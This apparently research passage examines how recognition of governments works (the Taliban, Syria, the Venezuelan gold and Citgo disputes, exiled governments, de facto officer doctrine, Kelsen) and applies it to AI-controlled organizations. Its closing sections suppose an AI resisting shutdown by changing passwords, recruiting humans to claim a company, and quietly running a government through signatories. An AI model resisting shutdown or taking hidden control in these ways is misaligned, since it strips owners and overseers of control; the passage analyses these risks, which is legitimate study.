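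Ker-Lindsay's two tests therefore give opposite results. China denies any intention to recognize the Taliban, yet it has exchanged ambassadors with them. The denial may limit what a court or another government can infer about China's legal position, but it makes little difference in Kabul, where the ambassador does the same job with or without it.

Lawyers also disagree about whether suing a country implies recognition of the regime that controls it. In September 2024 Germany, Australia, Canada and the Netherlands started a procedure under the United Nations convention on women's rights that could take Afghanistan to the International Court of Justice. Opinio Juris' *Judge Them by Their Actions, Not Their Words* (2025) argues that bringing such a case would imply recognition of the Taliban as Afghanistan's government. Hayyar accepts that the four countries have acknowledged the Taliban's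 position as the government, since only a government can carry out the convention, but finds no clear intention to recognize them. Hayyar's view fits the emphasis on intention better, and it allows governments to hold a regime to its obligations without rewarding it with recognition.

Treaties raise the same difficulty. Signing a bilateral treaty can imply recognition, according to the legal publication Lawfare. But *Topsy-Turvy Journey of the Taliban Recognition in International Law* (Trivedi, 2025) finds that many countries have signed treaties with the Taliban and reopened embassies without recognizing them. As governments more often sign such treaties while denying recognition, a treaty becomes weaker evidence of recognition.

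### Engagement without recognition

Scholars call this practice "engagement without recognition." Berg and Pegg (2018), in *Scrutinizing a Policy of “Engagement Without Recognition”*, used leaked American diplomatic cables from 2003 to 2010 to study how the United States dealt with five breakaway territories, including Abkhazia, Transnistria and Northern Cyprus. They assume that Washington sought leverage in conflicts that affected its interests. On that view, engagement is most likely where a territory matters strategically, whatever the merits of its claim to statehood.

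Recognition and close engagement also don't always go together. In *The Politics of Recognition and Engagement*, Armakolas and Ker-Lindsay sort European Union members by how they treat Kosovo. Some recognize it but have little to do with it, while others cooperate closely with it without recognizing it.

The strongest resistance to such dealings normally comes from the parent state, the country that lost the territory. Parent states fear "creeping recognition", in which many small dealings add up to acceptance. Caspersen (2018), in *Recognition, Status Quo or Reintegration*, replies that legal recognition does not build up this way. She also distinguishes hard engagement, which builds up a territory's institutions, from soft engagement, such as educational exchanges. Parent states rarely tolerate the hard kind. Georgian law forbids business with Abkhazia without the Georgian government's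 written permission, and Georgian worries about strengthening Abkhazia's institutions have hampered even European teacher training there.

Caspersen is right about the law, but the parent states' fear is still reasonable. Money, training and equipment help a territory govern better, and other states consider effective control when deciding whether to recognize the territory. Hard engagement can therefore strengthen a later case for recognition, even if every agreement includes a disclaimer.

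Some scholars think that routine contact is itself a kind of recognition. Bouris and Fernández-Molina, who studied the everyday work of Palestinian diplomats among others, argue that such work can produce social recognition without legal recognition, because people come to treat those who behave like diplomats as diplomats.

The Taliban could get other countries to deal with them as a government more easily than most breakaway territories can, because Afghanistan has no parent state to object. The government they overthrew survived mainly in its embassies. European countries have since closed some of these and let Taliban officials take over others.

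### The Taliban's diplomatic record

Zelin has the fullest data on how these dealings grew. He counted every diplomatic engagement the Taliban announced in their first five years in power and found 3,651, with 103 countries and other entities. That total counts each meeting once. The figures for individual countries add up to more because a meeting with several countries is counted once for each of them. In an earlier study running to February 2024, Zelin counted 1,382 meetings, or 1,582 when each participating country was counted separately.

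| Measure | Year one (to August 2022) | Year five (to August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced engagements | 387 | 844 |
| Countries engaged for the first time | 35 | 3 |
| Share of announcements mentioning consulates | 2% | 14% |
| Western share of engagements | about 16% | 5% |
| Share of meetings held in Kabul | about 55% | about 32% |

The Taliban's diplomatic engagements peaked at 952 in year three and then declined modestly. By then the Taliban had met nearly everyone willing to meet them. They engaged 37 new countries in year two but only eight in year four. Zelin reads the growing mentions of consulates and joint bodies as evidence that the Taliban have moved from adding new relationships to deepening existing ones. He expects this deepening to be much harder to reverse.

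The Western share of the Taliban's engagements fell from 16% of 387 to 5% of 844, but the number of Western engagements fell by about a third, from roughly 62 to 42. The Taliban's dealings with everyone else grew to about two and a half times their earlier level. Zelin says Western governments chose to pull back after the Taliban banned girls' education and women's employment. One effect was that Taliban announcements mentioned women or girls less often, 13 times in year three and twice in year four.

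Proximity and material interest explain the Taliban's partners better than ideology does. Iran, a Shia theocracy with little religious sympathy for the Taliban, had the most engagements, at 494, ahead of China, Turkey, Qatar and Uzbekistan. India had two engagements in the first two years and 39 in the fifth. Engagements with Pakistan, once the Taliban's patron, fell from 86 in year four to 33 as the two countries fought.

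These figures come from what the Taliban chose to announce. The Taliban have a motive to publicize meetings that make them look like a government, but foreign officials who don't want to be seen with them may ask them to keep quiet, so the figures probably understate discreet Western contact. They are more reliable as evidence of whom the Taliban wanted to be seen meeting. Zelin himself complains that the absence of Western diplomats has left Washington too dependent on the Taliban's account of events.

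### Russia goes first and nobody follows

Russia recognized the Taliban government in July 2025. It had already removed the Taliban from its list of terrorist organizations and accepted an ambassador from them. The Taliban's foreign minister, Amir Khan Muttaqi, called the decision brave and predicted it would set an example for others. Russia has since admitted the Taliban to regional talks as a "recognized member" and signed a military-technical agreement with them.

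Sixteen months later, no other state had followed. Iran, the Taliban's most frequent partner, was rumored to be next, but Iranian officials said they would decide after political and legal assessments, according to the news outlet Afghanistan International. Evidently, neither heavy engagement nor the example of a permanent member of the UN Security Council is enough to produce formal recognition.

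States were more willing to deal with the Taliban when they could accept an ambassador without announcing recognition. China did so in January 2024, the United Arab Emirates in August and Uzbekistan in October. Ambassadors from those three countries, Qatar and Belarus have also presented credentials, or copies of them, in Kabul, most recently Belarus's in November 2026.

Zelin argues that each recognition makes the next one easier. That fits the exchange of ambassadors but not formal recognition, which still seems hard for a second state to grant. The most likely reason is that governments can already get most of what they want from the Taliban without formal recognition, and granting it would annoy Western governments for little gain. The delay hurts the Taliban more, because they still can't get Afghanistan's UN seat or its central bank's frozen reserves.

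### Why Syria's new government moved faster

In Syria, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that had once belonged to al-Qaeda, overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Like the Taliban, the group and its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, were under UN sanctions. Zelin reports that the new government logged at least 4,000 engagements within about twenty months, more than the Taliban did in five years. Al-Sharaa has addressed the UN General Assembly and met President Trump several times, while the Taliban's supreme leader has not left Kandahar.

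Zelin attributes the difference mainly to conduct. Syria's new rulers rejected global jihadism, promised not to let anyone attack neighboring states from their territory, and reformed their institutions. They began to change while they still governed only the province of Idlib, so foreign governments had several years of evidence to judge them by. The Taliban have made no concessions on girls' schools and still call their closure temporary.

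Hayyar puts more weight on legal commitments. In Hayyar's account, governments accepted that the Taliban and al-Sharaa's regime were in control but made normal relations depend on respect for international law. They withheld recognition to put pressure on the Taliban, and threatened to withhold it to make al-Sharaa keep his promises. This departs from the Estrada doctrine, which rejects passing judgment on new rulers. Hayyar warns that powerful states can easily slip their own policy preferences into such conditions.

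A more cynical explanation is that Washington wanted a friendly government in Damascus more than one in Kabul. Zelin answers that the Taliban had been asked for less and still refused. But he concedes that the United States coordinated its Syria policy with Turkey, the Gulf states and Europe, and had no comparable plan for Afghanistan.

Western approval seems to explain only part of why Syria had more engagements than the Taliban. Western states, Japan and South Korea accounted for 32% of Syria's engagements, against 7% of the Taliban's over the same period. Syria still had about 2,700 engagements with everyone else, or roughly 1,600 a year. In their busiest year, the Taliban had 952 with all countries combined.

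Reform could explain some of this wider gap, since neighbors also fear jihadists. Coordination may explain more of it, because a government in Asia or Africa takes little risk in meeting al-Sharaa once Washington, Ankara and Riyadh have done so. Two cases cannot show how much each cause contributed, especially since Syria and Afghanistan also differ in location, wealth and history with the United States.

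### A threshold model of acceptance

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how much can depend on a few early movers when a decision, such as joining a riot or a strike, becomes safer as more people make it. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts even if no one else has, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits for 50 others.

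Suppose ten counterparties are deciding whether to deal with a new regime. Each has a threshold, the number of others that must already be dealing with the regime before it will, and the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The counterparty with threshold 0 starts, then the one with threshold 1 joins, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten deal with the regime. If n counterparties are dealing with it now, the number in the next round is F(n), the count of counterparties whose threshold is n or lower. Growth stops when F(n) = n.

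If a single threshold rises from 1 to 2, the counterparty with threshold 0 still starts, but nobody is willing to be second, so F(1) = 1 and the process stops at one counterparty.

| Thresholds | Average threshold | Counterparties that end up dealing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 4.6 | 9 |

In the last row, the same small change makes the most reluctant counterparty unwilling to deal under any circumstances. The regime loses that one relationship and keeps the other nine. Persuading a cautious early mover to wait can therefore matter far more than persuading the last counterparty to refuse.

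In the stalled case, the regime could also exploit this by offering one of the two counterparties with threshold 2 a mine or a port on favorable terms. Two counterparties would then be dealing with the regime, so the other one with threshold 2 would join, and the rest would follow. Once everyone has joined, the regime could withdraw the special terms, because each counterparty would see nine others dealing with the regime and have no reason to leave.

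Granovetter warned, based on such examples, that outsiders cannot safely infer what people want from what the group does. A foreign ministry that saw only one country dealing with the regime might conclude that the other nine were firmly opposed, when they were almost as willing as in the case where all ten joined. The same caution applies to the Taliban, which only Russia has recognized. Other governments may be waiting for a second state to recognize the Taliban, or they may never intend to do so, and the outcome would look the same.

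Granovetter did not try to explain where the model's thresholds come from, which is most of the politics of recognition. The model also counts every counterparty equally, although American acceptance plainly influenced other governments' choices about Syria more than Nicaragua's could have. The simple version doesn't allow governments to withdraw, yet China's engagements with the Taliban fell from 135 in year three to 46 in year five. It also treats dealing as a yes-or-no choice. A government might instead have a threshold of 0 for talks, 3 for an ambassador and 40 for formal recognition, which would help explain why contact spread quickly and recognition did not.

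### What would carry over to an AI-controlled organization

The practical need that starts this process is the part that transfers most easily to an AI-controlled organization. If an AI-controlled company ran the scheduling at a large port, shipping lines would first contact it to get a berth. They would then agree rules with it for delays and priority cargo, assign staff to deal with it, and perhaps join a standing committee with it. Even if everyone involved could truthfully call the company only a contractor, its scheduling would determine which ships came in, much as the Taliban decide who crosses the border whatever title foreign diplomats give them.

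The need to deal with an AI-controlled organization would often be weaker, though. Uzbekistan shares a border with Afghanistan, so it has to deal with whoever controls the country, and a government that wants to deport Afghans has to deal with whoever controls the airports. A shipping line that dislikes a port's scheduler may be able to use another port, and the port may be able to hire another company. An AI-controlled organization would be about as hard to avoid as a ruler who controls territory only if those dealing with it had no good substitute for what it provided.

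The law of implied recognition would not transfer directly to an AI-controlled company. Accepting an ambassador implies recognition because only states send and receive ambassadors. Signing a contract with a company implies only that it can make contracts, as any ordinary firm can, and not that others must obey it. Commerce has no equivalent act from which observers could tell that a supplier had come to hold authority over others.

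An AI-controlled organization would usually have no parent state to contest its authority. When a foreign minister visits Northern Cyprus, the Cypriot government protests within hours. If control of a company passed gradually from its managers to an AI system, those managers would be best placed to object, but they might be content to keep their titles and salaries. Regulators or shareholders could object instead, but only if they noticed the change.

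The threshold model would probably also work differently for an AI-controlled organization. Governments decide separately whether to deal with the Taliban, but banks and suppliers might all vet new customers with similar AI software, which would give them similar thresholds. Ten firms with a threshold of 0 would all start dealing with the organization at once, while ten with a threshold of 1 would each wait for another to go first, so none would start. Acceptance could then come suddenly or not at all, without a period in which a few firms had moved early and the rest had time to reconsider.

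The model also depends on counterparties knowing whom they are dealing with. Foreign ministries knew who the Taliban were, and those that refused to recognize them did so deliberately. An AI-controlled company with a human as its nominal director might never face such a refusal, because its bank and suppliers would think they were dealing with an ordinary firm.

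## What does recognition give that control on the ground does not?

Control on the ground gives a ruler taxes, courts and police, but recognition determines who may use the rights a state holds abroad. These include its bank deposits and companies, standing in foreign courts, immunity from lawsuits, power to make treaties and seats in international bodies. A ruler without recognition may meet regularly with foreign ministers and still be unable to withdraw the country's money from a bank in London. The rights belong to the state, so they outlast any particular government. When two groups claim to act for the same state, foreign banks and courts have to decide whose instructions to accept.

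### Two boards and the gold in London

Venezuela had two rival central bank boards for years. In the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v "Guaidó Board"* (2021), Lord Lloyd-Jones explains how this happened. In May 2018 President Nicolás Maduro claimed victory in an election that Britain considered deeply flawed. In January 2019 the National Assembly declared that Maduro had usurped the presidency and that its leader, Juan Guaidó, was interim president. Britain recognized Guaidó on February 4.

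Maduro had already appointed a president of the central bank. In July 2019 Guaidó appointed a separate board to manage the bank's reserves abroad, and a week later Venezuela's highest court declared the board's appointment void. The Bank of England held Venezuelan gold then worth about $1.95 billion, and Deutsche Bank owed the central bank about $120 million from a gold swap. The Bank of England and Deutsche Bank both received conflicting instructions. An English court appointed receivers to hold the money from the swap, and Deutsche Bank paid them. In May 2020 Maduro's board sued the Bank of England for refusing its instructions, and the Bank of England asked the court which board it should follow.

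The High Court sided with Guaidó's board, but the Court of Appeal thought Britain might have recognized Guaidó as the person entitled to be president while recognizing Maduro, by implication, as the person who actually exercised the powers of the office. Britain's conduct gave some support to this view. Its ambassador had stayed in Caracas, Venezuela's existing ambassador had stayed in London, and Britain had declined to give Guaidó's representative diplomatic status.

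### The "one voice" rule

In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Court of Appeal's reasoning. Under what it called the one voice principle, British courts treat the government's statements about who leads a foreign state as conclusive. The foreign secretary had clearly recognized Guaidó, which meant that Britain did not recognize Maduro. The judges therefore had no reason to infer anything from the ambassadors. The court added that the old distinction between de jure and de facto recognition was no longer likely to be useful in British courts.

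The judges also declined to question Guaidó's appointments to the board, because British courts generally accept what a foreign state's executive does within its own territory. They left the lower court to decide whether to give effect to the Venezuelan judgments against those appointments, but ruled that no British court could do so if the Venezuelan judges had relied on the view that Guaidó was not president. Deka Chambers' *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised* (2023) describes a later decision that confirmed this approach.

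No court in the case made any finding about who controlled Venezuela. Taft, by contrast, decided the Tinoco arbitration by looking at who had actually governed. As an international arbitrator, he owed no deference to any government's foreign policy. A national judge has to defer to the foreign policy of their own government, so a regime that would pass Taft's test can still lose in a London or New York court.

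### Where the gold stands now

American forces captured Maduro on January 3, 2026, and his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Two days later, Britain's foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, told Parliament that Britain would continue to withhold recognition, according to City AM's *Future of Bank of England’s Venezuelan gold back in spotlight*. Cooper said the aim was to maintain pressure for a transition to democracy. Venezuela's gold stayed in the Bank of England's vault even though neither of the original claimants, Maduro and Guaidó, was still in office. Guaidó's interim presidency had ended about three years earlier.

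In August, Rodríguez's government and the opposition agreed to claim the gold together to pay for rebuilding after earthquakes in June that killed more than 6,000 people. The 31 tonnes were by then worth about $4 billion. An opposition negotiator said the money would go through accounts at the US Treasury and that international firms would audit the spending (IntelliNews, *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts*, 2026). The British government repeated that it was not a party to the court case (Maturana, *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn*, 2026).

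The gold had still not moved in early December, when Chris Elmore became the first British minister to visit Venezuela in 16 years. He met Rodríguez, but the British embassy said the Bank of England could not act without a new court order on who has legal authority over the reserves (MercoPress' *Venezuela presses London over gold held at the Bank of England* (2026)). The joint claim should make that order easier to get, since the two sides no longer want to give the bank opposite instructions. A British statement recognizing Rodríguez would probably help more, because the courts would have to accept it.

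### Standing in American courts

American courts follow a similar rule. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that only the president can formally recognize a foreign government. The United States had recognized Guaidó in 2019 and later backed the opposition-led assembly elected in 2015. Bloomberg's *Venezuela Investors Are Facing A Legal Minefield as US Recalibrates Stance* (2026) describes how lawyers for the exiled opposition went on representing Venezuela in American courts for about two months after Maduro's capture, even as President Trump praised Rodríguez. Recognition had also brought the opposition money. The first Trump administration gave it access to more than $300 million in frozen central bank funds.

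On March 10, 2026, the US government told a federal court in New York that it recognized Delcy Rodríguez as the "sole" head of state able to act for Venezuela. The filing determines who can appoint the country's lawyers, answer claims and defend its assets, according to MercoPress' *U.S. formalizes before court its recognition of Delcy Rodríguez* (2026). Many Venezuelan lawyers consider her presidency unlawful, but Caracas Chronicles' *The US Has Recognized Delcy Rodríguez. What Now?* points out that their objection makes no difference to an American judge.

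The largest asset at stake is Citgo, a Houston refining company that belongs to Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA. Its three refineries can process 813,000 barrels of oil a day. Opposition-appointed directors took control of Citgo in February 2019. Argus Media's *Ruling affirms Citgo risk to Venezuelan debts* reports that later that year a federal appeals court let Guaidó's lawyers speak for Venezuela, although it saw reason to believe that he lacked "meaningful control" over the country or PDVSA.

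Speaking for Venezuela did not free the opposition from Venezuela's debts. A federal judge in Delaware put the shares in Citgo's parent company up for auction to pay the country's creditors. In November 2025, the judge approved a $5.9 billion bid from Amber Energy, an affiliate of the hedge fund Elliott. Venezuela appealed, calling the price "grossly inadequate," according to Argus Media's *US Citgo sale hangs in the balance* (2026).

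The change of recognition then raised the question of who was bringing the appeal. In June 2026 Crystallex, a Canadian mining company that Venezuela owes money, asked the appeals court to make Venezuela's lawyers prove their authority, and within a week Venezuela had a new law firm (Law360's *Crystallex International Corp v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela*). On October 21 a lawyer for PDVSA told the court that the company was preparing to appoint new boards for Citgo and its parent (Ciudad CCS' *Pdvsa prevé nombrar nuevas juntas directivas para sus filiales en EEUU*).

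The sale of Citgo remains unsettled. At the end of November, Gold Reserve, a losing bidder, asked the Delaware court to cancel the sale and reopen the auction, citing a bid of $12.13 billion (Mann 2026, *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction*). When Washington recognized Rodríguez, her team still needed permission from the US Treasury to take over Citgo's American subsidiaries. Recognition has therefore given her government the right to defend Citgo, though it may still lose the company.

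### Immunity from foreign courts

International law protects a serving head of state from prosecution in other countries' courts. Manuel Noriega claimed this protection after American troops brought him to Florida in 1990 to face drug charges. He had run Panama for years, but an American appeals court rejected his claim in 1997, partly because the United States had never recognized him as Panama's head of state. Maduro's lawyers face a similar obstacle, since the United States had stopped recognizing him as president seven years before his capture.

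A state's property has its own immunity, whether or not anyone recognizes the state's government. Afghanistan's central bank had about $7 billion at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York when the Taliban took Kabul in 2021. The United States froze the money, and in 2022 it moved half to a Swiss fund in which the Taliban have no say. Families of people killed in the September 11 attacks had won court judgments against the Taliban and tried to collect from the other half.

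In February 2023 the federal judge George Daniels refused to let the Taliban's creditors take the Afghan central bank's reserves. He could treat the reserves as the Taliban's only if he found that the Taliban were Afghanistan's government, and he could not do so because the president had not recognized them. The lack of recognition thus kept the reserves from both the Taliban and their creditors.

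### Afghanistan's seat at the United Nations

The Taliban also lack Afghanistan's seat at the United Nations, which Naseer Ahmed Faiq, a diplomat from the former government's mission, still occupies. Each year a nine-member Credentials Committee, which includes the United States, Russia and China, considers who may represent each member state. It has put off a decision on the Taliban every year since 2021, according to Just Security's *A System Working*, an August 2026 article by a diplomat at Afghanistan's mission in Geneva. Russia's formal recognition of the Taliban has not changed this.

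Holding the seat gives these diplomats some of the state's powers. The Geneva mission presented Afghanistan's human rights report to the UN in April 2024 and received 243 recommendations from 70 states. In June 2025 the committee that monitors the UN convention on women's rights reviewed another report from the mission, and former officials and women's rights leaders in exile answered its questions. The committee had invited the Taliban, who did not reply. But the mission cannot carry out any of the recommendations it accepts. It also lacks the money to cover its expenses, and the General Assembly suspended Afghanistan's vote in 2024.

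The diplomat argues that the refusal has worked. It has denied the Taliban the status they most want, kept a record of abuses that prosecutors can use, and given Afghan women a place to speak that the Taliban do not control. The diplomat has an interest in this conclusion, since recognition of the Taliban would probably end the mission. But the claim about status is easy to verify, because the Taliban have repeatedly asked for the seat without getting it.

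The same article contains most of the evidence that refusing recognition has changed little inside the country. About 2.2 million girls are shut out of secondary school and university. About 120,000 people took the 2026 university entrance exams, and for the fourth year in a row, none were women. A criminal procedure code enacted in January 2026 lets a husband beat his wife without punishment unless he leaves open wounds or broken bones. Critics of the asset freeze say it left Afghan banks severely short of cash and hurt ordinary families more than their rulers.

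Both readings can be right. Withholding recognition reliably keeps assets and offices out of a regime's hands, but it is much less reliable at changing how the regime governs, particularly if the regime can tax trade at home and cares more about its policies than about the money abroad. Maduro lost access to the gold and to Citgo in 2019 but held power until American soldiers removed him. The Taliban might have been harsher, or might have won over more governments, if they had received the seat in 2021.

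### Governments in exile

Governments in exile can have recognition without control on the ground, the opposite of the Taliban's position. Stefan Talmon's study of such governments, *Recognition of Governments in International Law* (1998), distinguishes two things a state may mean when it recognizes a government. The state may be giving an opinion on the government's legal status, or only showing that it is willing to have official relations with it. Britain separated the two in Venezuela, where it called Guaidó president but kept its diplomatic relations with Maduro's officials.

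Exiles cannot pass a test of effective control. In later work, Talmon looked instead at whether the rulers at home hold power in breach of international law, and whether the exiles represent their people and are independent of the state that hosts them. The independence condition resembles the rule against puppet states and is just as hard to verify, because a host usually gives the exiles offices, money and protection.

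Poland's wartime government met these conditions well. Germany and the Soviet Union invaded the country in September 1939. President Ignacy Mościcki, interned in Romania, used his constitutional power to name a wartime successor and passed the office to Władysław Raczkiewicz in Paris. The new government moved to London when France fell in 1940. It governed no territory, but it commanded Polish forces in the west, sent ambassadors abroad and made treaties. Under a 1941 agreement, the Soviet Union released many Polish prisoners and deportees and let the Polish government raise an army from them. Poland was also one of the 26 countries that signed the Declaration by United Nations in January 1942.

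The Polish government in exile lost its recognition in 1945, although it controlled no less territory than it had in 1940. The Soviet Union broke off relations with it in 1943, after it asked the Red Cross to investigate the massacre of Polish officers at Katyn. The Soviet army then occupied Poland and installed a rival government. At Yalta in February 1945, Britain and the United States agreed to support a broader version of that rival government, and they transferred their recognition to it on July 5. A British Treasury committee wound up the exiles' affairs, and the embassy in London went to the new rulers. The exiles kept a president and cabinet until December 1990, when their last president, Ryszard Kaczorowski, handed the insignia of office to Lech Wałęsa, Poland's newly elected president.

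The Polish case shows that even a legally strong claim can depend entirely on the interests of the states that recognize it. Britain wanted Soviet cooperation, and the Polish exiles had no territory to bargain with. Washington's move from the Venezuelan opposition to Rodríguez was similar, since of the two, only Rodríguez could open the country's oil industry to foreign investors.

### An AI without these rights, or with rights already in place

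No court is known to have decided who may use a state's rights when an AI system makes its government's decisions. By analogy, an AI-controlled organization that took over a region's administration by force or by default would be in the Taliban's position. It could collect taxes and run the courts, but foreign banks would hold the region's deposits for someone else, and foreign courts would let someone else's lawyers represent the region. Owning an ordinary company would only partly help, because a company's rights would not let the organization claim a central bank's gold.

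An AI system that came to run an existing government from within would have all of these rights. Suppose a recognized president appointed a central bank board, and the board signed whatever instructions an AI system produced. The Bank of England would see valid signatures from validly appointed people. In the Venezuelan case, the judges asked whom Britain recognized and who had appointed the board, and nobody needed to ask who had drafted the board's instructions.

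The rules that protected Guaidó's board would also make such an arrangement hard to challenge in court. If Britain recognized the president, a judge could not decide that the AI system was the country's real ruler. The judge would also normally refuse to examine whether the president had chosen the board or had merely approved the system's list. The British government could withdraw its recognition, but only if it learned what was happening and was willing to say so publicly. Because the one voice rule keeps judges from contradicting diplomats, a court could not act on evidence the diplomats preferred to ignore.

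### Who speaks when an AI and its human board disagree?

No foreign ministry certifies who speaks for a company. Suppose an AI system manages a shipping company, the directors vote to switch it off, and it responds by changing the passwords. The directors and the system then send the company's bank conflicting instructions. A careful bank would probably refuse both sides and ask a court to decide, as the Bank of England did.

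The directors would have a strong case. A court in a company dispute would hear evidence on the company's constitution and on who had been properly appointed, instead of deferring to a minister. Holding the passwords would count for little. The system would do better if it found humans to claim the company in its place, such as a shareholder willing to appoint a rival board. The court would then face two sets of human directors, much as the English courts faced two Venezuelan boards, and might never learn that an AI system had organized one of them.

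Winning in court might not restore the directors' control. Like an exiled government, they could hold legal title to the company while the system still directed its ships, staff and customers. They might also settle with the system, as Venezuela's rivals did over the gold. If the directors agreed to sign the system's decisions in return for their salaries, they would give it their legal standing, and the bank would no longer have a conflict to report.

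A dispute between separately running copies of the same AI model would be harder to resolve. Two copies could hold the same passwords and records, and each could truthfully claim to be the system the board had put in charge. A vote among the copies would not settle the matter, since either could start more copies. The company could avoid this by deciding in advance which copy may give instructions and how a bank can identify it, or by requiring a named human to confirm large payments.

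Without such a rule, a court would probably turn to whichever human had the right to direct the company, and appoint receivers in the meantime. If no human owned or directed it, neither copy would have the better claim, and the money could stay frozen for years. The ships would still need fuel and crews, and suppliers and captains would probably follow whichever copy was running the schedules and could still pay them.

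## Can decisions made without valid authority still bind people?

Courts often uphold decisions made by someone without valid authority, because others relied on them and undoing them would harm innocent people. If a judge was never validly appointed, a court still has to decide what happens to the couples she divorced, who may have remarried, and the people she sentenced, who may still be in prison. Someone who holds power unlawfully can therefore still change other people's legal rights.

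### The de facto officer

A de facto officer is someone who holds a public office without a valid title to it. Courts treat that person's official acts as binding if the office exists in law and the person performs its duties and appears to hold it lawfully, for example through an election that later proves invalid. Tennessee's constitution required judges to be at least thirty, but when a younger man became a judge, any rulings he made before being removed by the proper procedure were binding.

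The leading American case on the de facto officer doctrine, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), explains why the doctrine exists. The public cannot investigate every official's title to office, and letting people dispute it in every proceeding would cause endless confusion. The doctrine protects the public rather than the officer, who generally cannot use it to claim benefits such as a salary. It also binds people who never relied on the officer. In *In re Manning* (1891), the Court let a prisoner's sentence stand because the man who imposed it was at least a de facto judge.

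But the bondholder in *Norton* lost. In March 1867 Tennessee's legislature replaced the justices of the peace who governed Shelby County with a board of five commissioners. The board issued county bonds to pay for $300,000 of railroad stock. Tennessee's highest court later ruled that the legislature had no power to create the board. Norton, who held 29 of the bonds, argued that the commissioners were at least de facto officers. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that nobody can hold, even de facto, an office that does not exist.

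Norton also argued that the county had ratified the bonds, since the restored justices had levied a tax to pay them. The court replied that only a body with the power to do something can ratify it. Buying the stock required a majority of the county's 45 justices to be present, but only 22 and then 12 had attended the meetings on the tax. By the time more of the bonds came due, a new state constitution required the consent of three-quarters of the voters.

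Illinois judges reached the opposite result on similar facts. They upheld the acts of a five-member county board even assuming that the statute creating it was invalid. One difference was that the Illinois board had governed for a time without question, while the justices in Shelby County had sued within a month.

### Companies that nobody properly formed

Company law has a similar rule. A de facto corporation is a business that courts treat as a corporation despite a mistake its founders made in forming it. In *Tulare Irrigation District v. Shepard* (1902), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a de facto corporation requires a law under which it could have been formed, an attempt to form it under that law, and actual use of corporate powers. The irrigation district in that case had tried to avoid paying its bonds by pointing to defects in its own formation. It had to pay because a valid law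 allowed such districts to exist.

Under the doctrine of corporation by estoppel, someone who has dealt with a business as a corporation cannot later gain an advantage by denying that it was one. In *Cranson v. International Business Machines* (1964), IBM sold typewriters on credit to a company whose lawyer had forgotten to file its incorporation papers. IBM then sued the company's president personally, but the Maryland court rejected the claim because IBM had relied on the company's credit, not the president's.

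Estoppel binds only the people who dealt with each other. A customer who accepted an AI-controlled company's invoices might be unable to deny that it was a company, but this would not bind the tax office or a stranger injured by one of its trucks. Some American states have also abolished or narrowed both doctrines by statute, since filing the papers correctly is now easy.

### Ordinary acts of unlawful governments

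Judges have tried to separate an unlawful government's routine work from its political aims. During the American Civil War, the secessionist government of Texas sold United States bonds to buy supplies, and Texas later sued to recover them. In *Texas v. White* (1869), the U.S. Supreme Court said that acts "necessary to peace and good order among citizens" are generally valid even if an unlawful government performs them. Its examples included laws on marriage, inheritance and the transfer of property. The Court said that acts were generally void if they supported the rebellion or were meant to defeat citizens' just rights.

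According to Oxford University Press' *Texas v. White*, the court barred payment to people who had bought the bonds from Texas during the Civil War. But if judges could question the bond sales, they might also have to question marriage licenses and wills. The court distinguished routine acts from support for the rebellion, so it could void the sales without invalidating the marriages.

Many acts that keep order also make a government without valid authority harder to remove. In *Baldy v. Hunter* (1898), the U.S. Supreme Court therefore looked at people's intentions. It treated ordinary transactions as blameless, even if they indirectly helped the Confederacy, unless someone proved that the parties meant to help it.

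The best-known international version of the rule concerns Namibia, which South Africa went on governing after the United Nations ended its mandate there. In an advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (1971) told UN members not to make treaties with South Africa on Namibia's behalf, send consuls there, or enter economic dealings that might entrench South African rule. The court considered South Africa's acts there invalid, but it made an exception for those, such as registering births, deaths and marriages, that others could not ignore without harming the inhabitants.

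The court added that a state's liability for harming other states depends on physical control of a territory, not on lawful title. South Africa therefore could not escape its duties by pointing out that its rule was illegal. By analogy, a company whose AI system ran a registry without authority should not be able to use that lack of authority as a defense against the people it harmed.

### Kelsen on revolution

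These doctrines all assume a valid legal order against which judges can measure the unlawful act. A successful revolution removes that standard. In *General Theory of Law and State*, the Austrian jurist Kelsen (1945) explained the effect of a revolution by asking why any rule is binding. A prison sentence is binding because a criminal statute authorizes it, and the statute is binding because the constitution authorizes the legislature. The constitution may derive from an earlier one, but eventually there is a first constitution that no earlier law authorized. Lawyers presuppose that people ought to obey it, and Kelsen called this presupposition the basic norm.

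In Kelsen's account, a revolution is any replacement of a legal order in a way that order did not provide for, whether the public or members of the government carry it out. If people generally obey the new order, lawyers start to presuppose a new basic norm, and the new rulers' acts become law. If the attempt fails, the same acts are treason under the old law. After a successful revolution, old statutes on theft or contracts may keep the same wording, but they are now binding because the new constitution adopts them.

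Kelsen thought that law must be effective to be valid, but that its effectiveness is not the reason it is valid, so power alone does not make law. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law* he compared effectiveness to food, which a man needs to stay alive, although being alive is not the same as being fed. Critics can fairly answer that the distinction matters little in practice to a judge after a coup, who would have to accept the new rulers once people generally obeyed them.

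Two courts used Kelsen's theory to treat a successful seizure of power as lawful. Pakistan's Supreme Court held in *Dosso* (1958) that the president's annulment of the constitution was a revolution, and that its success made it legal. Uganda's High Court reached the same conclusion in *Matovu* (1966), after the prime minister had seized all the powers of government. Pakistan's Supreme Court overruled *Dosso* in 1972, after General Yahya Khan had lost power, and called him a usurper.

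An AI system that took over a government by drafting what ministers signed would not cause a revolution in Kelsen's sense, because constitutionally authorized people would still issue every decree. Kelsen's theory also describes law as made by human beings, so it doesn't settle whether a decree that an AI system issued in its own name could be law, even if everyone obeyed it.

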